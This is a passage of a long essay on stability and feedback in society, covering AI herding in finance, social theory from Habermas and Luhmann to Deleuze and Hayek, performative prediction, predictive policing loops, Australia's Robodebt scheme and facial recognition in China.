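The strongest evidence that some instability comes with growth is a 2008 study by Romain Rancière, Aaron Tornell and Frank Westermann. They found that between 1960 and 2000, countries with occasional financial crises grew faster on average than countries with steady credit. Thailand, for example, outgrew India over the last two decades of the century despite a severe crisis in 1997. Their explanation was that risky borrowing let firms invest more where finance was poorly developed. On this account, fragility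 comes from the borrowing that speeds growth, not from suppressing small shocks. The people who lose their jobs in a crash may not have gained from the boom.

None of these studies compares governments that enforce calm with similar governments that do not. The studies are evidence against the general claim that stability slows economic growth, but they offer little evidence about the growth in a society's variety and capacities that Wiener and Simondon had in mind.

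### AI in banks and in the offices that regulate them

Danielsson has since worked with Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada to apply the argument about calm to AI. According to *Artificial intelligence and financial stability* (2026), 75 per cent of UK financial firms had adopted some form of AI by 2024. Three suppliers provided 44 per cent of the outside models these firms used, up from 18 per cent in 2022.

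Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, use game theory to study how this changes a crisis. When a shock hits, each bank has to choose whether to stay in the market or run, which means selling assets and withdrawing money from other banks. Suppose selling now costs a bank £5 million, and staying costs nothing if the trouble passes but £50 million if it becomes a crisis. The bank should sell if it puts the chance of a crisis above 10 per cent. If five banks with different models estimate 6, 8, 9, 12 and 14 per cent, two sell and the others can buy. If all five use the same model and it estimates 9 per cent, nobody sells and the market looks calm. If it estimates 11 per cent, they all sell, none of them is left to buy, and their sales may cause the crisis.

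Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) conclude in *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges* that AI smooths out small shocks and amplifies large ones. A crisis that used to unfold over days or weeks might take minutes or hours. Central banks could miss the danger because their indicators focus on the visible parts of the market, which would look steadier than before.

Regulators also use AI. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, expect it to do well at routine supervision, where data are plentiful, the rules seldom change and mistakes do little harm. Preventing crises is much harder because a typical OECD country has a systemic crisis in only one year out of 43, each crisis differs from the last, and the aims are unclear in advance. In a severe crisis, ministers, judges and central bankers meet to decide what to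 save and who will pay, and sometimes change the law to do it. In 1992 Sweden responded to its banking crisis by separating bad loans from sound banks, a method other countries later copied. Such decisions are goal-changing feedback under great pressure, and a program trained on past rules has few examples of them to learn from.

In *Artificial Intelligence*, a set of slides from August, Danielsson (2026) adds that regulators are likely to end up with the same few models as the banks. Neither will then see a weakness that the models miss, and when every bank reports the same reassuring picture, officials may take the agreement as evidence of safety. He argues similarly that each cyberattack the system absorbs on a calm day makes officials more confident, but the same attack during a cash shortage could turn into a crisis.

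The evidence for herding is mixed. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, simulated investors deciding whether to withdraw money from a fund. Programs that learned by trial and error acted together and were prone to runs. Large language models caused runs less often but behaved unpredictably. As Mint's *Recall Black Monday?* explains, they formed different beliefs about what the others would do, so only some withdrew. The result counts against the idea that all AI investors will act alike, but it gives regulators little reassurance.

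*Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) proposes a test of whether real institutions that use AI make the same errors. If they do, their returns should be no more spread out in turbulent markets than in calm ones. If they instead sell off their positions at different speeds, the spread should widen. The preliminary ratio between the two spreads was 1.08, which was not significantly different from 1. This fits the theory of shared errors, but noisy data could produce the same result.

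Danielsson and Uthemann recommend that central banks prepare to lend automatically when market indicators cross set limits, because officials could not meet in time. They think the promise itself would help, since a bank's AI is less likely to join a run if it predicts support. They also warn that banks may take more risk if they can count on a rescue, and suggest demanding good collateral. Minsky would have recognised the problem that a faster stabiliser may stop the next panic but encourage the borrowing that leads to a later one. Such a stabiliser therefore needs to be combined with limits on debt.

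### What carries over from forests to politics

Suppressing small shocks raises the risk of a large one when the small shocks would have removed something that otherwise accumulates, such as dry wood or debt. The danger is greatest when officials monitor the shocks but do not measure what is accumulating. Where nothing accumulates, suppression can simply do good. For example, a sprinkler that puts out a kitchen fire does not add fuel to the kitchen.

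Small failures also teach people things, but people can sometimes learn the same things without the damage. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report near misses to a system run by NASA, with some protection from penalties, and airlines can learn from these reports before a crash happens. Reporting works less well for dangers that produce no near misses. Financial stress tests have a similar limit because they cover only the failures that someone thought to include.

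Forests are a poor guide to politics in other ways. A small fire uses up fuel, but a small riot may leave people angrier and make the next one more likely, as in Maruyama's amplifying loops. Similarly, a recession can leave the unemployed deeper in debt. An ecologist can call a forest resilient when half the trees have died, as long as the species regrow, but a government that allowed small famines in order to keep its society adaptable would be sacrificing the people who starved.

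Resilience is not always desirable. Limn's *The Pre-History of Resilience in Ecological Research* traces how Holling's term became a norm for public health planning and infrastructure. Holling himself used it as a measure of persistence, and a dictatorship or a lake with hardly any trout can be very persistent.

Political repression does cause something like the build-up of fuel in a forest. The economist Timur Kuran argued in 1991 that the revolutions in eastern Europe had surprised almost everyone because people had hidden their opposition for years. Neither the governments nor their opponents knew how widespread it was, and each person who protested made it safer for the next. But North Korea's government has been repressive since 1948 and has not fallen, and a prediction of eventual collapse is very hard to test if it has no date.

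People can also remedy a grievance instead of suppressing it or letting it burn out. In 1990 Britain's new poll tax, a local charge on almost every adult, led to riots and mass refusal to pay. The police dealt with the riots, but Parliament also abolished the tax and by 1993 had replaced it with one based largely on the value of homes.

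## Social theory against the self-maintaining system, 1971 to 2022

Parliament had two reasons to abolish the poll tax. Millions of people were refusing to pay it, and many thought it unfair that a duke and a dustman in the same district owed the same amount. A theory of how states keep going can explain the first reason, but the second needs a judgement about what is right. In 1971 the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas and the sociologist Niklas Luhmann published a book debating whether a theory of society can do without such judgements.

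### An order that works and an order that is justified

Luhmann, a former civil servant, started from complexity, by which he meant that more could happen than anyone can take into account. A social system copes by selecting what to consider. A tax office, for example, can deal with millions of people because it asks about income and ignores whether they are lonely. Lehmann, in *Kann man mit Systemtheorie Gesellschaftskritik üben?*, stresses that for Luhmann the options left out stay available, so the office could start asking about disability next year. Luhmann even treated complexity as a measure of progress. In his theory a society advances by handling more possibilities, while a thermostat only keeps a temperature steady.

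Koenen (2012), in *Von der Liebe zur Theorie*, sets out Habermas's two main objections to Luhmann's theory. The first is that a system protects itself from a more complex environment, but the world as a whole has no environment, so its complexity cannot be a problem until people have given the world some meaning. The second, more political objection is that Luhmann replaced the question of survival with a list of problems, such as too much information, which an observer can recognise only by the trouble they cause to existing arrangements. Habermas thought this would bias the theory in favour of whatever already exists.

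Suppose a ministry wants to build a waste incinerator next to a town, and holds so many consultation meetings that its opponents give up. The ministry has reduced complexity and can start building. Habermas would still ask whether the residents could have accepted its reasons in a discussion without pressure, decided only by the better argument. Real discussions seldom meet this standard, but he held that people assume it is met whenever they argue seriously.

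Luhmann replied that a discussion is a system too, with its own limits, because people have to speak in turn and keep to the subject. He also thought people could live together quite well while believing each other's reasons were wrong, as long as they agreed on enough to carry on. Two neighbours can maintain a fence even if one does it out of religious duty and the other to protect the value of the house. This works less well for the incinerator, because the residents have not agreed to the burden they bear.

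Luhmann answered the charge that he defended the existing order by arguing that societies evolve. In his account, language lets people propose something new, media such as money, power and truth influence which proposals others accept, and new social systems make the results last. This explains how a social order changes, but not whether the change is good. Luhmann conceded that a world that had perfectly solved the problem of complexity would not necessarily be a good one to live in, and that arguments from complexity can have conservative effects.

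Lehmann argues that his method is critical because it compares everything that exists with other ways of doing the same job. Comparing prisons with electronic tags, for example, may show that many prisoners could safely live at home. But the comparison assumes that the job needs doing and does not address whether what the prisoners did should be a crime. In cybernetic terms, the method helps a society revise its means more than its goals.

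### Planning without the public

Two years later, in *Legitimation Crisis*, Habermas discussed Luhmann's view of planning. Luhmann held that a complex society had no choice but to leave comprehensive planning to an administration shielded from parties and the public. He presented this as a description rather than a recommendation. Because every decision leaves more options rejected than adopted, he argued, asking everyone to take an active part would make frustration a principle. The practical difficulty is real, since a meeting where 5,000 residents each spoke about the incinerator for three minutes would last 250 hours.

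Luhmann thought planning fell short because the administration was not yet independent enough. Habermas compared this with the views of three other German social scientists. Frieder Naschold thought the administration was already too independent, and Claus Offe blamed the contradictory demands that a capitalist economy makes on the state. Fritz Scharpf argued that central planners soon overload themselves when they try to change many connected things at once.

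Habermas conceded that real participation would probably reduce the state's capacity to plan. But if Scharpf was right, central planning would reach its own limit so early that the loss from participation might be small by comparison. Habermas thought the evidence leaned against Luhmann, though he relied mainly on other theorists and gave few measured results.

A later case supports him. In 2016 and 2017, an Irish assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens spent five weekends hearing evidence on the country's constitutional ban on abortion. They recommended changing it, and in 2018, 66.4 per cent of voters agreed. Decades of campaigning also contributed to this result, but the case shows that participation does not require everyone to speak and can change goals as well as methods.

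The theories of Habermas and Luhmann grew closer over time. Koenen notes that Habermas built the concept of a system into his main work of 1981, while Luhmann soon made communication his own basic concept. Harste, in *The Habermas/Luhmann-debate about legitimacy*, calls Habermas's 1992 book on law and democracy "more Luhmannian".

### Moves that change the rules

The French philosopher Jean-François Lyotard thought both men were wrong. In *The Postmodern Condition* (1979), a report on the state of knowledge written for Quebec's universities council, he pointed out that a cybernetic machine runs on information but has no way to correct the goals programmed into it, such as maximising its own performance. By performance he meant output compared with input, and he thought administrators increasingly judged research and teaching by this measure.

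Lyotard described society as a collection of "language games", a term from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. Giving an order, telling a story and reporting an experiment all follow different rules. Lyotard distinguished innovation, which improves performance under the present rules, from "paralogy", a move that may change the rules themselves and whose importance people often see only later. A funding body that judges a project by how much it will raise current output can therefore recognise an innovation but has no way to measure the value of paralogy.

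Alfred Wegener proposed his theory of continental drift in 1912, and most geologists rejected it until evidence from the sea floor persuaded them in the 1960s. In the 1920s, money spent on the theory would have looked wasted. But the geologists had a sound objection, since the forces Wegener suggested were much too weak to move continents. A long delay in accepting an idea therefore doesn't prove that anyone suppressed it.

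Lyotard distinguished between refuting people and excluding them. He used "terror" to mean the efficiency gained by removing a player from the game, or by threatening to. A geologist who loses an argument can come back with better evidence, but may be unable to after losing a post and a laboratory. Lyotard wrote that when a scientific institution shuts out a disruptive idea, it behaves like any other centre of power governed by homeostasis. "Terror" is too strong a word for a refused grant, but the distinction is useful.

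Lyotard thought the system needed unexpected moves to improve and accepted those that raised its performance. Under the same criterion, hardship gives nobody a right to help. The state relieves poverty only if this raises performance or if neglecting the poor could cause unrest. Real states do not follow the criterion so strictly. Many pay for hospice care, for instance, although this will not raise output and neglecting dying patients is unlikely to cause unrest.

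Lyotard also rejected Habermas's search for universal agreement, because he saw consensus as only a stage in a discussion whose real purpose is to produce new ideas. He thought any agreement on rules should be local, made by the people taking part and open to cancellation. This works less well when an agreement affects people who took no part in it. A factory and its neighbours upstream, for example, may agree on a level of waste that harms people downstream. Lyotard wanted a form of justice that did not depend on consensus, but he said little about how it would settle such a case.

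His argument against systems theory itself is weaker. He claimed that the theory has no scientific basis because science does not work as a stable system, but how physicists make discoveries is not evidence about how institutions such as tax offices work.

Lyotard's practical proposal was to give the public free access to the data banks. He had asked who would control access if a company like IBM put data banks on satellites. A similar policy has worked well for satellite images. Until 2008 the United States government sold images from its Landsat satellites, and customers bought about 25,000 in the best year. After the government made the images free, users were soon downloading more than 2 million a year. Researchers have used them to map forest loss around the world, which lets outsiders check a government's figures.

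Lyotard expected open data to turn public debate into a game of perfect information, in which every player can see all the moves so far. Chess is such a game, and a grandmaster still beats a beginner. A tenants' group with the same data as a large bank would still have fewer analysts. Some data banks also hold medical records, and opening those would expose patients without giving them any more say.

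### Control without walls

In 1990 the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze published a short essay, *Postscript on the Societies of Control*. Michel Foucault had described how modern states disciplined people in enclosed places such as schools, barracks, factories and prisons. Deleuze thought these enclosures were breaking down. He compared them to moulds, which give a person a fixed shape, and called the new form of control a "modulation" that keeps changing. Pupils used to finish school and then start work, but employees now face endless training and assessment.

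Deleuze took an example from his collaborator Félix Guattari, who imagined a city where people leave their homes and districts with an electronic card. The card may open a barrier on one day but not another, or only at certain hours. The computer that tracks everyone's position matters more than the barrier. Deleuze's French title uses the word *contrôle*, which has a sense that the English "control" loses. Johnson (2014), in *'French' Cybernetics*, explains that *contrôle* normally suggests checking something after the event more than steering it, so early French writers on cybernetics also used words for command and regulation. The card in Deleuze's example is used both to check people and to determine where they can go.

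Deleuze's modulation resembles the nursing index with a rising set point, so a moving target is not oppressive in itself. The trouble for his employee is that someone else moves the target and no performance is ever good enough to end the assessment. Individuals may change constantly while the firm's profits or the flow of people through the city stays steady.

The essay's predictions were partly right. Electronic passes and continuous assessment have spread, but not all the enclosures declined. The number of people in American prisons and jails roughly doubled between 1990 and 2008, to about 2.3 million. New forms of control can therefore add to the old ones without replacing them.

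*The Cybernetic Hypothesis* (2001), by Tiqqun, an anonymous group of French radicals, described cybernetics as a new technology of government that had replaced liberalism. Liberals had believed that people who pursued their own interests would produce a common good. Under the cybernetic belief, a system's need to survive steers each person's behaviour, and each person has to contribute to that survival. The essay quotes the French cybernetician Abraham Moles, whose ideal was a society protected against "all the accidents of the future".

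Moles's remark shows that at least one cybernetician wanted what the critics feared, but much of the essay's other evidence is poor. Tiqqun dates Deutsch's *The Nerves of Government* ten years too early and presents it as a plan for collecting all the information that subjects produce, leaving out Deutsch's warning that power lets its holders avoid learning. Tiqqun also says that the American military invented the internet to survive a nuclear attack. Paul Baran of the RAND Corporation did design a network for that purpose, but the builders of the Arpanet, the internet's forerunner, mainly wanted to let researchers share expensive computers.

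### Government that does not ask for reasons

In 2013, Antoinette Rouvroy and Thomas Berns gave a more exact account of what they called "algorithmic governmentality". The second word is Foucault's term for the ways authorities guide conduct. In their account, computers first collect very large amounts of data, often without a particular purpose. Programs then search the data for correlations and build profiles from them. Finally, an authority or company uses the profiles to predict people's behaviour and changes their surroundings to influence it.

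A city transport authority might, for example, want to prevent crowding on its trains. It records every journey, and a program finds that passengers with a certain travel pattern usually take the bus if the authority's app lists it first. The app then lists the bus first for the 1,000 passengers who fit this profile, and 700 of them switch. The trains are less crowded even though the profile was wrong about 300 people, and the authority uses those errors to improve the profile.

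One of the 700 may have needed the train to reach her father's bedside before work. If a law had banned travel before eight o'clock, she could have read it, broken it or challenged it in court. But nobody has forbidden her anything, and she may never learn that other passengers saw a different list. Rouvroy and Berns argue that such a system works with fragments of data about a person and with profiles that cover many people, so it bypasses people's own accounts of why they act. Because nobody has asked her to agree to anything, Habermas's question about justification never comes up.

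This is the strongest argument in the French literature on control, because it identifies a specific harm and the steps that lead to it. But authorities shaped behaviour through people's surroundings long before they had computers, with speed bumps, for example. Since 2012, British employers have had to enrol most workers in a pension automatically, and about nine in ten stay in. The scheme relies more on inertia than on reasons, yet Parliament debated it openly, and workers receive a letter and can leave. The harm to the train passenger comes largely from secrecy and having nobody to complain to. A city could fix both and still keep its app.

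### Hayek, Wiener and the market

Rouvroy and Berns drew on Simondon's ideas about how new forms emerge. Bardin and Ferrari later used his concept of metastability to criticise both cybernetics and government through markets. They argue that a neoliberal government regulates people's freedom in detail to keep markets in balance, rather than simply trusting an invisible hand. It silences disturbances or uses them to help the system adapt, and it expects people to be flexible but never lets them decide whether markets should have this role in government.

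Their best evidence is that Friedrich Hayek himself used the language of feedback. In *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, published in the 1970s, he wrote that people's expectations come to match through trial and error, by what cybernetics calls negative feedback. If a baker expects to sell 200 loaves but sells only 150, the baker makes fewer the next day, and the miller then sells less flour. Each response narrows the gap between what people expected and what happened, without anyone having to set a target for bread.

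Bardin and Ferrari stop quoting Hayek before he adds that this learning must constantly disappoint some expectations. The feedback he describes preserves a rough fit between people's plans while allowing a great deal of change, so the baker's income can vary and the bakery may close. It responds only to demand that someone can pay for, so a hungry person without money has no effect on the baker's figures. Hayek partly accepted this problem and supported a minimum income for people who could not earn one in the market.

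Wiener denied that free competition regulates itself. Bardin and Ferrari acknowledge this and say they are not simply equating cybernetics with neoliberalism. They claim the two have a deeper connection that went beyond Wiener's intentions, because both reduce society to something calculable and make its stability the purpose of government.

Bardin and Ferrari themselves report that Hayek was arguing in 1937, eleven years before Wiener's *Cybernetics* appeared, that society was too complex for theories of equilibrium or for deterministic planning. He had therefore largely reached his conclusion before cybernetics gave him a vocabulary for it. Chile's Cybersyn used the same ideas to run nationalised factories, so a belief in homeostasis does not commit a person to either markets or planning.

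### What would count against these theories

If two very different British policies both confirm Bardin and Ferrari's theory, it is hard to think of a policy that would not. Between 1980 and the mid-1990s, under governments that wanted markets to decide more, the number of British coal miners fell from more than 200,000 to fewer than 20,000, and whole towns lost the work they had been built around. A reader of Bardin and Ferrari could say that this was only variation within the market system. In 2020, the British government closed much of the economy to save lives and paid up to 80 per cent of the wages of employees who could not work. The same reader could say that this preserved the market for later.

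Bardin and Ferrari's article contains no case studies. Tiqqun goes further and says that the cybernetic hypothesis is no longer worth criticising and has to be "fought and defeated", which leaves little reason to look for contrary evidence. Habermas more candidly noted that nobody had found a way to test the related thesis that complex societies no longer need independent individuals, and admitted that he could not see how to settle the question directly with evidence.

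Parts of the critique could be tested. Researchers could follow similar public agencies for ten years, some of which rely heavily on automated feedback, and record each time an outside objection changed an agency's goals. If the automated agencies changed their goals as often as the others, this would count against the claim that such feedback closes off questions about goals. The researchers would have to read the files closely, because an agency that keeps missing its target may lower it and describe the change as a response to the public.

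## Predictive systems in policing, welfare and political control

An agency can continue its old priorities without anyone choosing to, if its software learns from records that its own past decisions produced. Suppose a tax office wants to find unpaid tax. Its developers need a target that a program can count, so they train the program on past audits to predict whether an audit will find a debt. Most of those audits were of small shops, because those were quick to do. The program gives small shops high scores, inspectors visit the highest-scoring ones, and the debts they find become next year's training data. The office learns more about small shops each year but very little about other taxpayers, even though nobody decided to leave large firms alone.

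Much of the harm from a predictive system can come from what it is designed to find. Hadi Elzayn and colleagues estimated in 2023 that the United States tax authority audited Black taxpayers at roughly three to five times the rate of others, although it did not collect data on race. They traced much of the gap to audits that looked for incorrect claims for tax credits that low-income workers often use, rather than for the largest sums of unpaid tax.

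### Forecasts that make themselves true

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In their example, a bank expects a customer to default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bridge forecast that put drivers off was also performative, but it made the outcome it predicted less likely.

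Developers usually respond to such changes by retraining the model on the newest data. *D*(*m*) denotes the data that appear when model *m* is in use. Model *m* is performatively stable if no other model has a smaller average error on *D*(*m*), so retraining on that data returns *m*. It is performatively optimal if no other model *n* would have a smaller average error on its own data, *D*(*n*), than *m* has on *D*(*m*).

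Suppose that 6 per cent of a bank's customers would default at its lowest interest rate. Each percentage point of predicted risk adds enough interest to push another 0.4 per cent of customers into default:

defaults = 6 + 0.4 × prediction

The bank begins by predicting no defaults, then uses each year's result as the next year's prediction. The error is the average squared difference between the prediction and what each customer did, with default counted as 1 and repayment as 0.

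| Predicted defaults | Actual defaults | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6% | 0.060 |
| 6% | 8.4% | 0.078 |
| 8.4% | 9.4% | 0.085 |
| 9.4% | 9.7% | 0.088 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |

The bank's forecast settles at 10 per cent, and an auditor would find that it matched the result exactly. But the bank's own interest rates caused four in every ten defaults, and the forecast's error grew each time the bank retrained its model. The bank would have done better to treat every customer as safe. Retraining cannot reveal this, because it compares models only on data that the current model produced.

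Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining reaches a stable point if the measure of error is well behaved and the data respond only weakly to the model. Under similar conditions, the stable model is also close to the best one, though how close varies by case. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example in which retraining leads steadily to the worst model available. The paper compares a stable model to a person in an online echo chamber, who hears only agreement.

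*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a forecaster can always find predictions that match the outcomes they help to cause, but that these predictions may explain none of the differences between people. An employment office, for example, might give each job seeker help in proportion to their predicted chance of finding work, so that every prediction comes true on average. If it predicts 50 per cent for everyone, half find work, but the forecast does not distinguish those who will from those who won't. If it predicts zero for everyone, nobody finds work and the forecast is never wrong. The office therefore cannot use accuracy to choose between forecasts. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) addresses the same danger in medicine, where if doctors withhold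 treatment from patients for whom a model predicts a poor outcome, those patients' deaths will seem to confirm the model.

The measure of success can also hide the problem. *Agentic Digital Twins* (2026) gives the example of a traffic routing system that aims for short, predictable journeys. The system settles on a rule that looks best when judged by the traffic that rule creates. Planners then see no reason in the data to ask whether another aim, such as quieter streets, would call for a different rule.

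Still, retraining does not always lock in its starting point. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, showed that it can recover a signal that does not depend on the model, even when the model's own influence is much stronger. This requires a penalty on large predictions, which statisticians call regularisation. Suppose that two videos have quality scores of 10 and 6. The time people spend watching each one equals its quality plus twice the site's last prediction, because the site promotes videos with high predictions. The penalty divides each new prediction by 4:

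new prediction = (quality + 2 × old prediction) / 4

If the site wrongly starts with 0 for the better video and 20 for the worse one, the next predictions are 2.5 and 11.5, then 3.75 and 7.25, then 4.4 and 5.1, then 4.7 and 4.1. The better video is ahead after four rounds, and the predictions settle at 5 and 3. Without the penalty, both predictions would grow forever and the worse video would stay ahead.

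The result is encouraging for video sites but applies less well to government. If promotion affected the worse video three times as strongly as its last prediction, instead of twice, the predictions would settle at 5 and 6, in the wrong order. The proof also assumes that every kind of case keeps appearing in the data, but patrols discover no crimes in districts they don't visit. The signal that remains is whatever the model did not cause, which in a society can include old inequalities. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of the field, adds that some methods of reaching a stable point may favour models with less varied data and so increase bias.

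### Patrols and crime records

At the bank, each retraining moved the forecast less than the one before. Police software can instead create positive feedback, enlarging a small difference until it dominates. The best-known program, PredPol, treated crimes rather like earthquakes, assuming that each one made others nearby more likely for a while. According to *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), it used the previous 180 days of records, including incidents that officers had discovered themselves. The primer cites an article by Haskins, which explains that the method suits earthquakes better than crime because seismographs are everywhere and will record an earthquake wherever it happens.

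*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models predictive policing with an urn of coloured balls. One officer covers two districts, and the urn holds a ball for every recorded crime, coloured by district. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching district. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour. The chance of finding a crime equals the district's true crime rate, so prejudice plays no part in the model.

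If the two districts have the same crime rate, the old records largely decide where patrols go. If A starts with 60 balls and B with 40, A's long-run share of patrols will probably be between 50 and 70 per cent, with no tendency to move towards half. The process preserves the imbalance in the old records but does not amplify it. If the crime rates differ even slightly, say 11 per cent in A and 10 per cent in B, A's share approaches 100 per cent.

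Residents also report crimes, regardless of where the officer is. Ensign and colleagues showed that these reports weaken the loop but do not remove it. The next table uses their formula, on the assumption that residents report crime at the true rate. They define A's fair share as its share of the crime.

| Crime rates in A and B | A's fair share of patrols | Using discovered crime only | Using discovered and reported crime equally |
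|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 10% | 50% | depends on old records and chance | 50% |
| 11% and 10% | 52.4% | 100% | 53.6% |
| 20% and 10% | 66.7% | 100% | 73.2% |

When reports are included, the error is small if the districts are similar and grows as they differ. A's share of patrols also approaches 100 per cent very slowly. Starting from 100 records in each district, with crime rates of 11 and 10 per cent, A would typically need about 3 trillion records before it drew 90 per cent of the patrols. The drift is much faster when crime rates differ more or when the software drops old records, which otherwise slow it. Ensign and colleagues tried both on estimates of drug use in Oakland, California, giving each record a 1 per cent chance of disappearing each day. The district with the most crime ended up with all the patrols, although its fair share against the next district was only 56.7 per cent.

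The proposed remedy is to discard some of the records. If the officer goes to A on 90 per cent of days, the police discard 90 per cent of the crimes discovered in A and 10 per cent of those discovered in B. If crime rates are equal, both districts then add records at the same speed. The police can do this without changing the software, and in simulations it brought patrols close to their fair shares.

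The remedy depends on officers and residents recording crime equally well everywhere. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026), which discusses a knife-crime model at West Midlands Police in Britain, warns that people report crime differently, so even a system that uses only their reports needs care. The urn model also leaves out deterrence. If patrols prevent crime, a heavily patrolled district will produce fewer records and the loop will partly correct itself.

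Police who stop using predictive software need another way to decide where to patrol, such as hotspot policing, which sends officers to places with a lot of past crime. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) compared the two methods for Baltimore. Predictive policing was fairer and more accurate, but in most scenarios its bias grew faster. A city that switched to it might therefore benefit at first but do worse later, and would notice only if it kept measuring the results. The findings also depended on which crime records the simulation used. When it used all crimes, the algorithms commonly over-policed only Sandtown-Winchester, a Black neighbourhood.

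### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a fixed formula, rather than one learned from data, to recover welfare overpayments. It kept running for years while people pointed out that the formula was wrong.

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. Robodebt instead took a person's income over a longer period, often a whole year, and divided it equally between the fortnights. Suppose a student earns nothing for half the year and receives A$500 a fortnight in benefits, then finds a job that pays A$1,300 a fortnight and stops claiming. The student earns A$16,900 that year, an average of A$650 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150, then by this formula the student should have received only A$250 a fortnight. The result is a debt of A$3,250, although the student owes nothing.

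The social policy scholar Peter Whiteford examined robodebt's use of income averaging for the later inquiry. In *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation), he pointed out that the method suited students particularly badly because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. The department asked people to explain the difference between the two sets of figures, and applied the average if they could not. The scheme went back to the financial year 2010–11, so people might have to find payslips more than five years old (APRA, *Robodebt Royal Commission*, 2024).

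*Accountability and justice*, a paper calling for an inquiry, puts the unlawful debts at A$1.73 billion, raised against about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. When people paid without disputing their debts, the scheme looked more successful.

Many people contested their Robodebt debts. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* reports that oversight agencies held several inquiries and that the first tier of the appeals tribunal rejected income averaging in numerous cases. But each ruling applied only to the person who had appealed, and the tribunal did not publish first-tier decisions. The department did not appeal these decisions to the second tier, where a published ruling would have been much harder to ignore. The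 appeals therefore corrected individual debts without changing the method. Changing it would have required what Wiener called a feedback of policies.

Government lawyers had also warned officials in 2014, before the scheme began, that using averages in this way would need a change in the law. The government went ahead without one and included the expected savings in its budget, so admitting the mistake later would have cost it money and caused embarrassment.

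According to the summary of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's report, public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016, but the government did not stop raising debts based solely on averaged income until November 2019. That month it also conceded in the Federal Court that one such debt, against Deanna Amato, had no proper legal basis. In 2020 it settled a class action and reduced all debts based on averaging to zero. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

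The commission, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. It found that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Extracts in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) show that it also strongly criticised two of the watchdogs, the Commonwealth Ombudsman and the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner. One of its 57 recommendations, listed in The Standard's *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt scheme*, was for a body with the power to monitor automated decisions. In a sealed chapter, the commission referred key figures for civil or criminal action.

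### Accountability sinks and power

Robodebt fits what the British writer Dan Davies calls an accountability sink. In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), which revives Stafford Beer's ideas, Davies describes how organisations hand decisions to a rule or procedure so that nobody seems to have made them. For instance, a passenger can complain to an airline's gate attendant about a boarding rule, but the attendant cannot change the rule and may have no way to pass on the complaint. Davies's remedy is better feedback from the people a decision affects to the people who could change it.

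The political scientist Margaret Levi welcomes the return of cybernetics but thinks that Davies says too little about power. Her example in the Niskanen Center's *When politics dams feedback* is the Colorado River. After the Homestead Act of 1862, the government gave settlers in the dry Southwest plots large enough to support a family in the wetter Midwest. Most of the settlers failed, and wealthier farmers took over the land. A 1922 compact divided the water among states that kept competing for it, and powerful farmers and cities pressed for expensive dams. The authorities ignored Mexico, weaker states, small farmers and Indigenous peoples. Levi argues that they did so because of politics rather than poor communication, and that they continued after scientists had explained the damage.

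Robodebt supports Levi's main point. Tribunal members told the department in writing that averaging was wrong, so a better channel would only have delivered a message that officials already had. Deutsch's description of power as not having to learn fits the department as well as it fits the dam builders. Davies's idea instead explains how so many people could administer an unlawful scheme when each handled only a small part of it. The two explanations also imply different remedies. A monitoring body that can only read files and write reports would improve feedback, while one that can suspend a program would also change who has power.

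Levi adds that an organisation needs a way to decide between conflicting messages. Taxpayers may reasonably want the state to recover real overpayments, while people on low incomes need protection from false debts. More information about both concerns does not determine how many false debts are acceptable. Australian law had already settled part of that question, because the state had no right to collect debts it could not properly establish.

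### Facial recognition and unrest in China

Chinese police buy predictive technology partly to keep political order, so its effect on order is a fair test of whether it works. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined news records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with a database of almost 3 million government contracts. They identified 7,837 Chinese firms that worked on facial recognition and 28,023 contracts for public security agencies to buy from these firms.

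Local police bought more facial recognition technology after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture, a unit of local government, rose by one standard deviation, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. A booming local economy might have caused both, so Beraja and colleagues also used the weather to predict unrest. A thunderstorm can affect whether people gather, but it is not in itself a reason to buy facial recognition. They used a statistical procedure to choose the useful predictors from 18 weather measures, combined with whether unrest was occurring elsewhere in China that day. Unrest predicted this way raised purchases by 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

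They then examined whether the technology reduced unrest. A one-standard-deviation increase in weather that favoured protest normally raised unrest by about 0.92 standard deviations. Where the police had accumulated one standard deviation more facial recognition, the effect fell by a quarter, to about 0.69. Larger stocks of both facial recognition and surveillance cameras cut it by more than half, while cameras alone made no clear difference. Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, did not have the same effect, which makes it less likely that the result reflects fewer protests in well-run or modern prefectures. The estimate for facial recognition alone is borderline statistically significant in the simplest version of the analysis, but clearer after allowing for population.

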